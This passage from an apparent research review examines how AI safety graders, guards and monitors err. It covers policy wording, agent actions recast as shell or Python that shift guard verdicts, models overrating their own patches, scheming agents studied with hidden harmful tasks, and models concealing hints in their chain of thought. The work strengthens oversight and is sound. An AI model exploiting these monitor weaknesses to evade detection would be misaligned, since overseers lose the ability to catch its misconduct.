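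### Ordinary policies and unfamiliar ones

Weng and colleagues also have the best evidence that graders' verdicts depend on their instructions. They wrote a strict policy, with wording such as "any violation", and a lenient policy covering the same risks, with wording such as "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the grader. Of the 516 changes across five graders, all but one went from unsafe to safe, as expected. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest grader in the study, changed 59% of its verdicts, all from unsafe to safe.

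The two studies may differ because both of Weng's policies are ordinary, while Alloula's definition B condemns content that developers train models to treat as harmless. Neither study tested this explanation. A grader could also satisfy Weng's test by becoming more lenient about everything, since the direction of a change doesn't show that it happened on the right records. The graders' age may matter too, since the newest large model Alloula and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, was among the most responsive to new definitions.

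Models also have difficulty with long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5 found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when they had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when they used invented terminology that the model had to learn from the prompt.

These scores understate how well graders judge individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. The policies had about 16, 29 and 33 rules on average at the three levels. If errors were independent, a grader that judged 96% of rules correctly would get the whole list right in about 52% of cases at the first level and 31% at the second. Longer policies could therefore explain most of the drop between these levels. The third score corresponds to judging about 94% of rules correctly, so the invented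 terms also seem to have made the task somewhat harder. Models wrote the policies and voted on the correct answers. Human experts agreed with those answers in over 90% of the cases they reviewed, but errors in the labels may also lower the scores.

Checking one rule at a time helped. With the whole policy in its prompt, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model for applying custom policies, found the exact set in 2.0% of cases at the second level. This rose to 42.3% when it judged each rule separately, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already gathered for it. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, instead trained small guards to apply policies that users supply. Their four-billion-parameter version reached 89.3% accuracy on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so a guard that does well on one set of policies may do worse on another.

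### Outputs the grader wasn't checked on

A grader that applies the right definition can still misclassify an unfamiliar kind of output. Developers typically compare a grader with human labels on a fixed set of responses, and evaluators then use it on new models and new attacks (methods for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders stay accurate when the models and attacks change. They gave four open models 100 HarmBench requests, both plainly and with four kinds of attack. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

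Four specialised safety graders judged a subset of 2,746 outputs, balanced so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Their average accuracy was about 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing. That is a Youden's J of about 0.14, so on outputs like these a real improvement of 10 percentage points would appear as about 1.4 points.

Adjusting the graders' strictness would not have helped much, because they were poor at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. For outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that the grader JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Random scoring would give 50%. A majority vote would not have solved the problem either, because the graders tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four graders were each right on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that the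 other three all got wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues blame three differences between these outputs and the ones developers use for checking:

- **Attack:** an attack can distort a response until it no longer resembles an ordinary harmful answer.
- **Tested model:** each model has its own style. On plain requests, HarmBench's grader was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.
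- **Topic:** subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. On the 41 requests that were easiest to grade, average accuracy was 70%, though part of this gain is luck, because Schwinn and colleagues chose the requests using the same labels.

*MultiBreak* (2026) found that one grader agreed with human labels on 13% of one tested model's responses and 91% of another's.

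### How far the near-chance result reaches

The 57% figure applies to an unusually hard sample. To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only outputs that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any grader should get right. If 90% of all outputs were obvious refusals, and a grader judged 99% of those and 57% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 95%. A grader can therefore be near chance on the hard cases and still reach the high agreement that developers report.

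The selection also makes the cause harder to identify. Plain requests, with no attack, were among the hardest to grade for Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks can't explain that, but the filter might, because if graders share weaknesses, they are likely to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT on the harmless outputs it scored as harmful. A fair test of the three differences would need ordinary outputs from the models and topics that developers used in their original checks, selected with the same filter.

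The experiment can't show how much harm graders miss overall, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT didn't flag. The correction that Schwinn and colleagues apply to attack success rates has the same limit. They multiply each rate by the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed were harmful, which removes false alarms but doesn't account for missed harm. In one comparison, the correction moved the attack with the highest measured success rate to last place.

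Differing definitions of harm may also explain some of the errors. The human raters counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, and each grader had its own definition. All four graders date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how a current frontier model with a carefully written prompt would perform.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of labelled outputs as both 6,642 and 6,442, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to the larger figure. It mentions four attack methods in one place and five in another, where the fifth is the plain request. Average accuracy before selecting the easier requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. The most important error is that the paper describes the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the sample, when they are 22%. About four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample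 were therefore false.

### Comparing attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that the grader judges harmful. Researchers use it to compare models and attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say two rates can be compared only if both stand for the same kind of quantity and each measures that quantity accurately.

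Success rates can't show which of two attacks is more effective if the successes were counted by different rules. In one published comparison, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the older one had only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

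The second condition fails if the requests or the grader don't match the definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests shows that a model answers them, but not that it is unsafe.

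Unequal grader errors can also distort a comparison even when the grader is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe models and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The sensitivity and specificity below follow from their figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
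| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 points worse because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. With false alarms and misses both expressed as shares of all responses:

measured rate − true rate = false alarms − misses

1 − accuracy = false alarms + misses

For model A, the grader has 8% false alarms and 12% misses, so the measured rate is 4 points too low. For model B, it has 15% false alarms and 5% misses, so the rate is 10 points too high. The grader is 80% accurate on both models because accuracy depends only on the sum of the two errors, while the bias depends on the difference between them. At that accuracy, a measured rate could be up to 20 points too high or too low.

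The choice of grader can change which model appears more vulnerable to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT model used as the grader gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. They recommend that evaluators report a grader's performance separately for each tested model and each attack, and correct the success rates statistically where the grader's errors differ.

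Comparisons within one model can be more reliable. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared attack success on the same models under two conditions. Four graders agreed on which condition had the higher success rate, although their absolute rates differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed mainly about whether an unfinished piece of attack code counts as a success. The paper therefore reports the difference between conditions as its result and treats the absolute rate as specific to the grader. Such comparisons are most reliable when the two conditions produce similar kinds of output, since a change in style could also change the grader's errors.

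*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an audit of its grader's accuracy on each of 15 tested models. The researchers required at least 85% accuracy overall and 75% on every model, and planned to replace the grader and relabel every response if any model fell below its minimum. Two people labelled a sample without knowing which model had produced a response or what the grader had decided. The grader passed when the researchers weighted accuracy to account for how they had drawn the sample, and its lowest accuracy on any model was 78.2%. But it failed the original rule, which used unweighted accuracy, because it scored 75.8% overall and below 75% on six models. Even at the weighted accuracy of 78.2%, grader errors could bias the measured rate for that model by almost 22 percentage points.

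## What in a monitor's prompt and input changes its verdicts?

A monitor's verdict depends on its instructions and on how its input presents the agent's actions. One 2026 experiment removed parts of a long monitoring prompt, and another from the same year rewrote agents' actions as Python code or shell commands without changing what the actions do.

### Removing parts of the prompt

Apollo Research, an AI safety company that also sells monitoring software, experimented with prompts in *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026). The experiment started with a prompt of about 281 lines in 15 components, including a definition of the failure to look for, a procedure to work through in writing, a rubric describing each severity score from 1 to 10, and a worked example. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the prompt to score 1,094 transcripts of coding agents. The transcripts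 covered five types of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, security problems and unauthorised deletions.

Apollo Research then removed parts of the prompt one at a time and compared the monitors' scores with a set of reference scores. With the full prompt, the mean error, or average distance from the reference scores, was 0.975 points on the 10-point scale. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well a monitor orders the transcripts by severity, was 0.827, where 1 is a perfect match. Both figures are averages over the three models and five failure types.

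| Part removed | Lines left | Change in mean error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | 211 | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Severity rubric | 262 | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | 229 | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Instruction to judge only the agent, not the user | 263 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| List of mitigating and aggravating factors | 256 | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Definition of the failure | 261 | −0.008 | +0.002 |
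| Questions about context, with the list of factors | 245 | −0.017 | +0.002 |
| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour | 240 | −0.028 | +0.005 |

Apollo Research estimated the noise by resampling the transcripts at random, and found that changes of less than about 0.04 in error or 0.05 in rank correlation could be due to chance. Only the first three removals raised the error by more than that, and removing the worked example barely did. Only removing the written-out reasoning clearly affected the rank correlation. According to the experiment's summary, monitors did slightly worse with the lists of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour than with an instruction to use their judgement, but that difference is within the noise.

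Removing the definition of the failure made no measurable difference. Alloula and colleagues found something similar when they removed the definition of harm from graders' prompts. The definition of the failure may simply have been redundant, because the rubric and the lists describe the same failure in other words.

Written-out reasoning helps a monitor much less when the model can already reason privately before it answers. Many current models can do this, but Apollo Research had switched this native reasoning off, so without the written procedure the monitors had to score a long transcript straight away. In one version of the test, removing the whole procedure raised the error by 0.330 with native reasoning off but by only 0.062 with it set to high. For ignored instructions, monitors at the high setting did better without the procedure, by 0.20 points. Native reasoning made no measurable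 difference when the full prompt was in place. A lab that uses a reasoning model as its monitor should therefore see a much smaller rise in error if it leaves the procedure out.

### Alerts above a fixed score

Removing the rubric or the example shifted the scores but barely changed the order of the transcripts. The shift matters little if a lab's staff use the scores only to pick the 50 worst transcripts to read each week, but it can change how many alerts they get if every score of 7 or more triggers one.

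Suppose a monitor raises an alert for any transcript that scores 7 or more, and that out of 1,000 transcripts, 30 reach that threshold and another 50 score 6. A prompt change that raises every score by one point produces 80 alerts instead of 30, although the agents did the same things and the same transcripts still score highest. Lowering every score by one point removes the alerts for transcripts that scored 7.

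A lab can't use the mean error to predict whether a prompt edit will produce more or fewer alerts, because the mean error treats a score that is too high the same as one that is too low. Averaging over three models can also hide shifts in opposite directions. To measure the change, the lab has to count the alerts on the same transcripts before and after the edit.

Changing the model can affect a monitor's verdicts more than changing the prompt. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a bug and write tests, but ran a full production pipeline and changed production data. The reference score was 8. GPT-5.5 gave the transcript a 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6, Claude Opus 4.8 a 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 2, so only GPT-5.5 would have raised an alert at a threshold of 7. GPT-5.5 also gave a 7 to an agent that had saved a website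 token to a configuration file, although such tokens are public by design and the reference score was 2. A threshold that suits one model may therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another.

Some deployed monitors use fixed thresholds. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a product that checks a coding agent's actions as they happen. By default, it blocks actions that its final monitor scores at 6 or more, but customers can choose a different threshold.

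In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, set the alert threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its assigned task. If a lab recalculates this threshold after every change to the prompt, a new prompt that raises all scores equally won't change the alerts. Recalculating can't restore a monitor's ability to rank transcripts, so it wouldn't make up for the loss of written-out reasoning.

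### Shorter prompts

Apollo Research also removed several components together and rewrote the prompt in fewer words. The table gives changes from the full prompt.

| What remained | Lines | Change in mean error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, rubric, example, instruction to judge only the agent | 185 | +0.013 | −0.001 |
| Reasoning, rubric, example | 166 | +0.059 | −0.009 |
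| Reasoning, example | 147 | +0.161 | −0.005 |
| Reasoning, rubric | 114 | +0.191 | −0.029 |
| Reasoning only | 95 | +0.471 | −0.021 |
| Most components, condensed | 127 | +0.044 | −0.014 |
| All components except the example, very condensed | 74 | +0.064 | −0.014 |
| Short definition, rubric and instruction to reason | 34 | +0.173 | −0.053 |

A third of the prompt could be cut with no measurable loss in performance. The rubric and the example partly substitute for each other. Compared with the 166-line prompt, removing the rubric adds 0.10 to the error and removing the example adds 0.13, but removing both adds 0.41. Either one may be enough to show the monitor roughly what each score means. With neither, the error is almost half a point higher than with the full prompt, but the change in rank correlation is within the noise, so a team that checked only the ranking would miss the increase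 in error.

Condensing the prompt's text increased the error less than deleting components did. The condensed 127-line prompt had an error only 0.044 above the original's, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for prompts that Apollo Research cut to a similar length. Even the 34-line prompt, which keeps the rubric, had a much smaller error than the 95-line prompt without it.

The effects varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of failure. The 74-line prompt increased the error by 0.36 for exposed credentials and reduced it by 0.15 for ignored instructions. The 34-line prompt increased it by 0.61 for exposed personal data but hardly changed it for security problems. A lab that shortens its prompt should therefore check each type of failure separately.

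Apollo Research found that every shortened version of its prompt for Watcher Live performed worse, and it recommends very detailed prompts. Caching a long prompt and reusing it for each action removes most of its cost. Watcher Live judges single actions rather than whole transcripts, so a monitor that judges whole transcripts may need a different amount of text.

### Where the reference scores come from

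The reference scores in the ablation also come from language models. Apollo Research inserted failures of a chosen severity into real coding sessions. Several models, given information about the inserted failures, then scored each transcript and reviewed and corrected the scores in stages. The company adjusted this pipeline until its scores matched the staff's judgement in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand.

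The hand check makes the scores more credible, but the test is still partly circular. The pipeline used the severity rubric, so a monitor without the rubric isn't given the scale its scores are compared against. Removing the rubric is therefore almost certain to increase the error, and Apollo Research says the increase isn't surprising. The increase of 0.084 shows that the rubric brings a monitor's scores closer to the pipeline's, but not that it makes them a better measure of the actual harm.

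The result for written-out reasoning may have the same weakness. When Apollo Research built reference scores for Watcher Live, models worked best when explicitly told to write out their reasoning. If the models that produced the ablation's reference scores followed similar steps, a monitor following the same steps would tend to agree with those models, including on their mistakes. That agreement could affect both the rank correlation and the error. Human scores for a few hundred of the transcripts would show how much of each effect is real.

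### Choosing between whole prompts

Labels from a program avoid this circularity. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used 7,500 agent runs to test how well monitors detect scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its users wouldn't want. In half of the runs, they gave the agent a hidden harmful task, and a program confirmed that the agent had completed it. The monitors saw the agent's actions but not its private reasoning, which some other monitors also read.

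The researchers compared 15 prompts, 12 of them written by language models. They selected the best on artificial transcripts and then tested it on the real runs. They measured how well a monitor ranks scheming runs above harmless ones at false-positive rates below 20%, on a scale where random scoring gives 0.1 and perfect scoring gives 1. For the open model Kimi K2.6, the selected prompt scored 0.19 higher than an untuned baseline. Further rewriting by hand, automatic optimisation and extra training of the model brought no significant improvement.

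Prompt wording can therefore affect how well a monitor tells bad behavior from good, as well as how strict it is. The two studies probably differ on this because Apollo Research removed parts of a detailed prompt, while Storf and colleagues compared complete prompts, including some minimal ones. A monitor may gain a lot from a reasonably good prompt and very little from further polishing. The researchers also excluded the 49% of hidden-task runs in which the agent hadn't completed the hidden task, which left fairly clear-cut cases. Subtler cases might show larger differences between good prompts.

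Storf and colleagues also found that correcting one kind of mistake often caused another. They explain that an instruction such as "Be more suspicious of file deletions" changes a monitor's suspicion of every transcript, not just those with deletions. An engineer who adds the line after a missed deletion may get more false alarms on unrelated work. To limit this, the researchers wrote five versions of each new instruction, from a gentle hint to a strict rule, and kept the one that performed best across a whole validation set.

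Asking a monitor for evidence can have a similar effect. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on pairs of harmless and misbehaving responses to the same task. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and the other also asked the monitor to quote evidence whenever it reported misbehaviour. For explicit violations such as insecure code, asking for evidence reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. It made little difference for responses that gave in to a misleading cue, which the monitors often missed with either prompt.

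Yang and colleagues suggest that asking monitors for quotations encourages them to over-interpret text that is easy to quote. In its ablation, Apollo Research also asked for quotations, but it had the monitor quote every relevant passage, harmless or not, before choosing a score. That may be a safer way to ask for evidence, though neither group compared the two.

### The same action in JSON, Python and shell

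A guard can also change its verdict when its prompt stays the same and only the form of the agent's action changes. Guards are usually tested on tool calls in JSON, a standard format for structured data that gives the name of a tool and its settings. Many coding agents instead write Python code or a shell command and pass it to a general-purpose tool that runs it. A hotel booking could reach the guard in any of these forms:

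| Form | What the guard sees |
|---|---|
| JSON | `reserve_hotel` with `{"hotel": "Riverside"}` |
| Python | `execute_python` with the code `reserve_hotel(hotel='Riverside')` |
| Shell | `execute_bash` with the command `reserve_hotel --hotel Riverside` |

In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether guards give the same verdict on an action when its form changes but the user's request, the earlier steps and the label stay the same. They took agents' actions, labelled safe or unsafe, from a benchmark introduced in *ToolSafe* (2026). The main test used 1,220 actions from AgentDojo, where agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and 718 from AgentHarm, where the user's own request is malicious.

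The comparison is fair only if each rewritten action does the same thing as the original. A program rewrote the actions, which avoids the small changes in meaning that a language model might introduce. A parser then turned each Python or shell version back into a tool name and settings, which had to match the original exactly. All 6,764 actions that the program could rewrite passed this check, so the original labels still apply to the new versions.

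### Placebo controls

Demirkiran and Ernstberger used two placebos, edits that shouldn't affect a guard's verdict, to test whether even trivial changes to its input shift its verdicts slightly. Repeat runs with an identical prompt can't show this. One placebo adds a single space after the action. The other leaves the action unchanged and adds the Python tool's definition to the guard's list of tools, because the rewritten versions of the action also need a new tool on that list.

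The rewrite's effect is the share of verdicts that changed under it minus the share that changed under the placebo. For TS-Guard, a guard from *ToolSafe*, 19.4% of verdicts on AgentDojo changed with the shell version, 15.6 percentage points more than with the placebo.

One placebo, an extra space, changed 4.1% of Llama 4 Maverick's verdicts on AgentDojo. A second, an extra tool definition, raised the model's sensitivity there by 3.7 points, an increase that would otherwise have looked like an effect of Python code. This placebo is a less suitable control for the shell version, because it adds the definition of the Python tool rather than the shell tool. Two other models varied so much that Demirkiran and Ernstberger reported only their noise.

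### Which guards changed their verdicts

The main results cover five specialised guards (small models trained to judge agents) and five general-purpose models. The table shows the results on AgentDojo when the action's format changed from JSON to a shell command.

| Guard | False-positive rate with JSON | Change with shell (pp) | Change in sensitivity with shell (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 |
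| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Four of the five specialised guards had higher false-positive rates (the share of harmless actions they blocked) when actions were written as shell commands instead of JSON, with increases of 21 to 47 percentage points. Out of 1,000 harmless actions, TS-Guard would block about 78 in JSON form and 290 in shell form. Python had a smaller effect, raising TS-Guard's false-positive rate by 5.3 points. For the two frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, switching from JSON to code changed sensitivity and false-positive rates by at most 3.4 points on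 either benchmark.

Judging by Demirkiran and Ernstberger's figures, TS-Guard became both worse at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones and more cautious. Its discrimination (d′) fell from about 2.6 to 2.2, and its threshold (c) fell from about 0.1 to −0.5. They interpret the change as a loss of discrimination rather than greater caution. Safiron lost nearly all of its discrimination. With shell commands, it blocked about 66% of unsafe actions and 63% of harmless ones.

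StepGuard shows that a small specialised guard can be stable. It has four billion parameters, and *StepGuard* (2026) reports an accuracy of 84.8% on single actions. The guard's developers trained it on sets of different actions in the same context. This may have made it more sensitive to what an action does, but five guards are too few to establish the cause. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also cite an earlier finding by Chen (2026) in *TraceSafe* that guards' accuracy on tool use depends more on their skill with structured data than on their resistance to jailbreak attacks.

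Guards with similar accuracy on JSON can respond differently to shell commands. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard and StepGuard had balanced accuracies of 75.2% and 75.4% with JSON. With shell commands, TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose by 12.6 points, while StepGuard's fell by 0.5 points. A lab that compared them only on JSON would have missed this difference. Setting the alert threshold by false-positive rate, as METR does, wouldn't help either if the harmless runs used to set it were in JSON and the deployed agent used shell commands.

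The largest increases call for some caution, because Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent were designed to judge plans or whole transcripts and did poorly on single actions even in JSON. AgentDoG blocked 63% of harmless actions before any rewriting. Of the specialised guards, only StepGuard, which was stable, and TS-Guard, which wasn't, were tested on the task they were designed for. TS-Guard's problem seems to be general, because its false-positive rate also rose by 37.8 percentage points on a third set of 4,826 actions.

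Each false positive interrupts the agent with a message that may change what it does next. The monitor's errors also carry over into the measured effectiveness of the control protocol, a set of procedures for using an AI model safely even if it can't be trusted.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also show how to remove the effect for the actions they tested. A parser of about forty lines converts the Python or shell version back into JSON before it reaches the guard. The guard then receives its original input, so it returns its original verdict. The parser only handles simple calls with every value written out, and the researchers don't present it as a defence for arbitrary code. A lab whose agents write longer programs would need to test its guard on those programs.

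### The agent's explanation of its action

Agents often write a short rationale before they act, and a guard may see this text along with the action. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the rationale but left the JSON call unchanged, Claude Sonnet 5's false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points with no loss of sensitivity. Rationales in AgentDojo often repeat the malicious instruction that the agent has just read, which can make a harmless action look suspicious.

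Other guards became stricter without the rationale. The false-positive rate on AgentDojo rose by 3.6 points for Llama 4 Maverick, 5.0 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 11.9 for AgentDoG, perhaps because the rationale had explained why a harmless action was needed. StepGuard's verdicts changed no more than they did with the placebo. A lab therefore has to test its own guard to learn whether hiding the rationale will make it stricter or more lenient.

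In a further test with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the guard, removing the agent's rationale lowered sensitivity on AgentHarm by 4.4 points when the guard couldn't see the user's request, but caused no loss when it could. Gemini seems to infer an action's purpose from the request when possible, and otherwise from the rationale. The evidence is limited, since only 11 unsafe actions went from blocked to allowed in the test without the request, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.9 to 8.4 points. Nobody ran the same test on the specialised guards.

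For Watcher Live, Apollo Research found that removing the agent's messages from the record also reduced the monitor's performance. Removing tool output reduced it only slightly and saved a lot of money, because tool output makes up most of the text. More context almost always helped, which fits the results for Llama, Nemotron and AgentDoG better than those for Claude.

### When a model judges its own action

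When an agent's own model checks its work, where the action appears in the conversation affects the verdict. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate code patches and used the software's test results as the correct answers. In a fresh conversation, with the patch in the user's message, the monitor had a 99% chance of rating a working patch above a broken one. That fell to 92% when the model had written the patch in its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply, mainly because it rated broken patches higher.

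Telling the monitor who wrote the patch hardly changed its ratings. In a test with insecure patches in a fresh conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the patch to the monitor itself, to another model or to no one. Phrases such as "judge this fairly" also made little difference. Rewording the question would probably not fix the bias, but moving the action into a new conversation largely avoids it.

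Labs often check monitors on saved transcripts from other models, which would overstate how well a model judges the actions it has just taken. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's patch in the monitor's own turn, the figure stayed at 99%. The tests used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

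## Do findings about a model's written reasoning depend on the classifier?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and labs use monitors to check it for signs of misconduct. A chain of thought is faithful if it states what influenced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to tell what the model did, such as whether it cheated. Researchers usually measure both with a classifier, which may be a language model or a list of phrases to search for. The choice of classifier can change a model's measured faithfulness by more than 30 percentage points and change which model looks most faithful.

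### Three classifiers on the same cases

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three classifiers to label whether the same 10,276 chains of thought acknowledged a hint. The chains of thought come from a companion study, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), in which 12 open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Young kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had probably influenced it.

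The simplest classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and rated 74.4% of the cases faithful. The second, a pipeline, searched for the same patterns and then had three language models vote on the cases with no match. It rated 82.6% faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and rated 69.7% faithful.

The largest gap for a single model was 30.6 points, for Qwen3.5-27B, which was 98.9% faithful according to the pipeline and 68.3% according to Sonnet. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the pattern search gave 37.5% and the pipeline 67.4%, presumably because this model often referred to hints in words that weren't on the search's list. A fixed list of phrases can therefore lower a model's score because of its style.

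Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the pipeline and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The order changed for 15 of the 66 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.55. The average in Zhang's HarmBench experiment was 0.89. Zhang's templates all used the same definition of harm, whereas Young's classifiers differed in what they counted as faithful.

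These results make a faithfulness rate hard to interpret on its own. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. For a model of the same name, Young reported 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet. The two studies used different prompts and model versions, so the classifier may explain only part of the difference.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

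The classifiers disagreed much more about some hints than others. The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Type of hint | Faithful, pipeline | Faithful, Sonnet | Verdicts that differ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests an answer (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.5% | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before (consistency) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 49.1% | 0.11 |
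| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 29.3% | 0.36 |
| The answer comes from improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 17.7% | 0.35 |
| The answer appears in grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 19.2% | 0.42 |

(The table omits the pattern search because Young's figures for it by type of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%.)

The choice of classifier can reverse a conclusion about which influences models conceal. *Lie to Me* used Sonnet's verdicts for its main results and reported that sycophancy hints were among the kinds models acknowledged least often. The pipeline classified sycophancy hints as acknowledged more often than any other kind.

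Young traces much of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The pattern search classifies this as faithful because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the text presents the answer as the result of an independent analysis. Both can be correct, since the pattern search tests whether the model mentions the hint and Sonnet judges whether the model acknowledges relying on it.

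The right question depends on the lab's purpose. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim of independent analysis is probably misleading, and a researcher studying honesty should count the response as a failure. For monitoring, a mention of the hint may still be enough, because it shows that the professor's suggestion might have affected the answer.

For sycophancy hints, this difference could account for almost all of the disagreement. The pipeline accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the pipeline rejected, so Sonnet seems to have applied a stricter test to the same mentions. The kappa of 0.06 is the highest possible when one classifier accepts 97.3% of cases and the other 53.9%, so it doesn't imply that the classifiers were barely better than guessing.

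The difference in definition can't explain all of the disagreements. A chain of thought can't present a hint as a reason without referring to it somehow, so when Sonnet accepts a case that the pipeline rejects, either the pipeline missed a reference or Sonnet saw one that wasn't there. This happened 722 times, in about a quarter of the 2,768 disagreements. Many of these cases involved metadata. In one, the model wrote that an answer seemed to fit the "expected format", which Sonnet read as an indirect reference to the hint.

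Such errors can cancel out in the overall rate. For hints in grading code, the pipeline accepted 313 cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted 230 that the pipeline rejected. The two rates are therefore only 2.9 percentage points apart, although the classifiers disagreed on almost one case in five. A researcher who compared only the rates would think the classifiers were nearly interchangeable.

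Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so we don't know how many of the remaining disagreements are errors. The classifiers also differed in more than their definitions. For example, the pipeline's three models saw at most 4,000 characters of the reasoning and might have missed a later reference. A researcher could isolate the effect of the definition by asking one model both questions about the same full texts. Young recommends publishing the classifier's full prompt and giving a range from at least two classifiers, such as 69.7% to 82.6%.

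### From faithfulness to monitorability

A monitor doesn't always need a complete account of how a model reached its answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose chain of thought skips 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that can supply the product can still follow the calculation. OpenAI, where Guan and colleagues work, therefore tries to measure monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitoring.

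Monitoring can fail because the chain of thought omits the relevant information or because the monitor can't interpret the information that is there. A low score doesn't show which happened. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) therefore describes monitorability as a property of both the monitor and the model it monitors. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) instead defines it as an intrinsic property of the tested model, but measures it with OpenAI's metric, which is calculated from a monitor's errors.

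OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations of three types. Intervention tests change something in the task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

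The suite scores monitors with a metric called g-mean²:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

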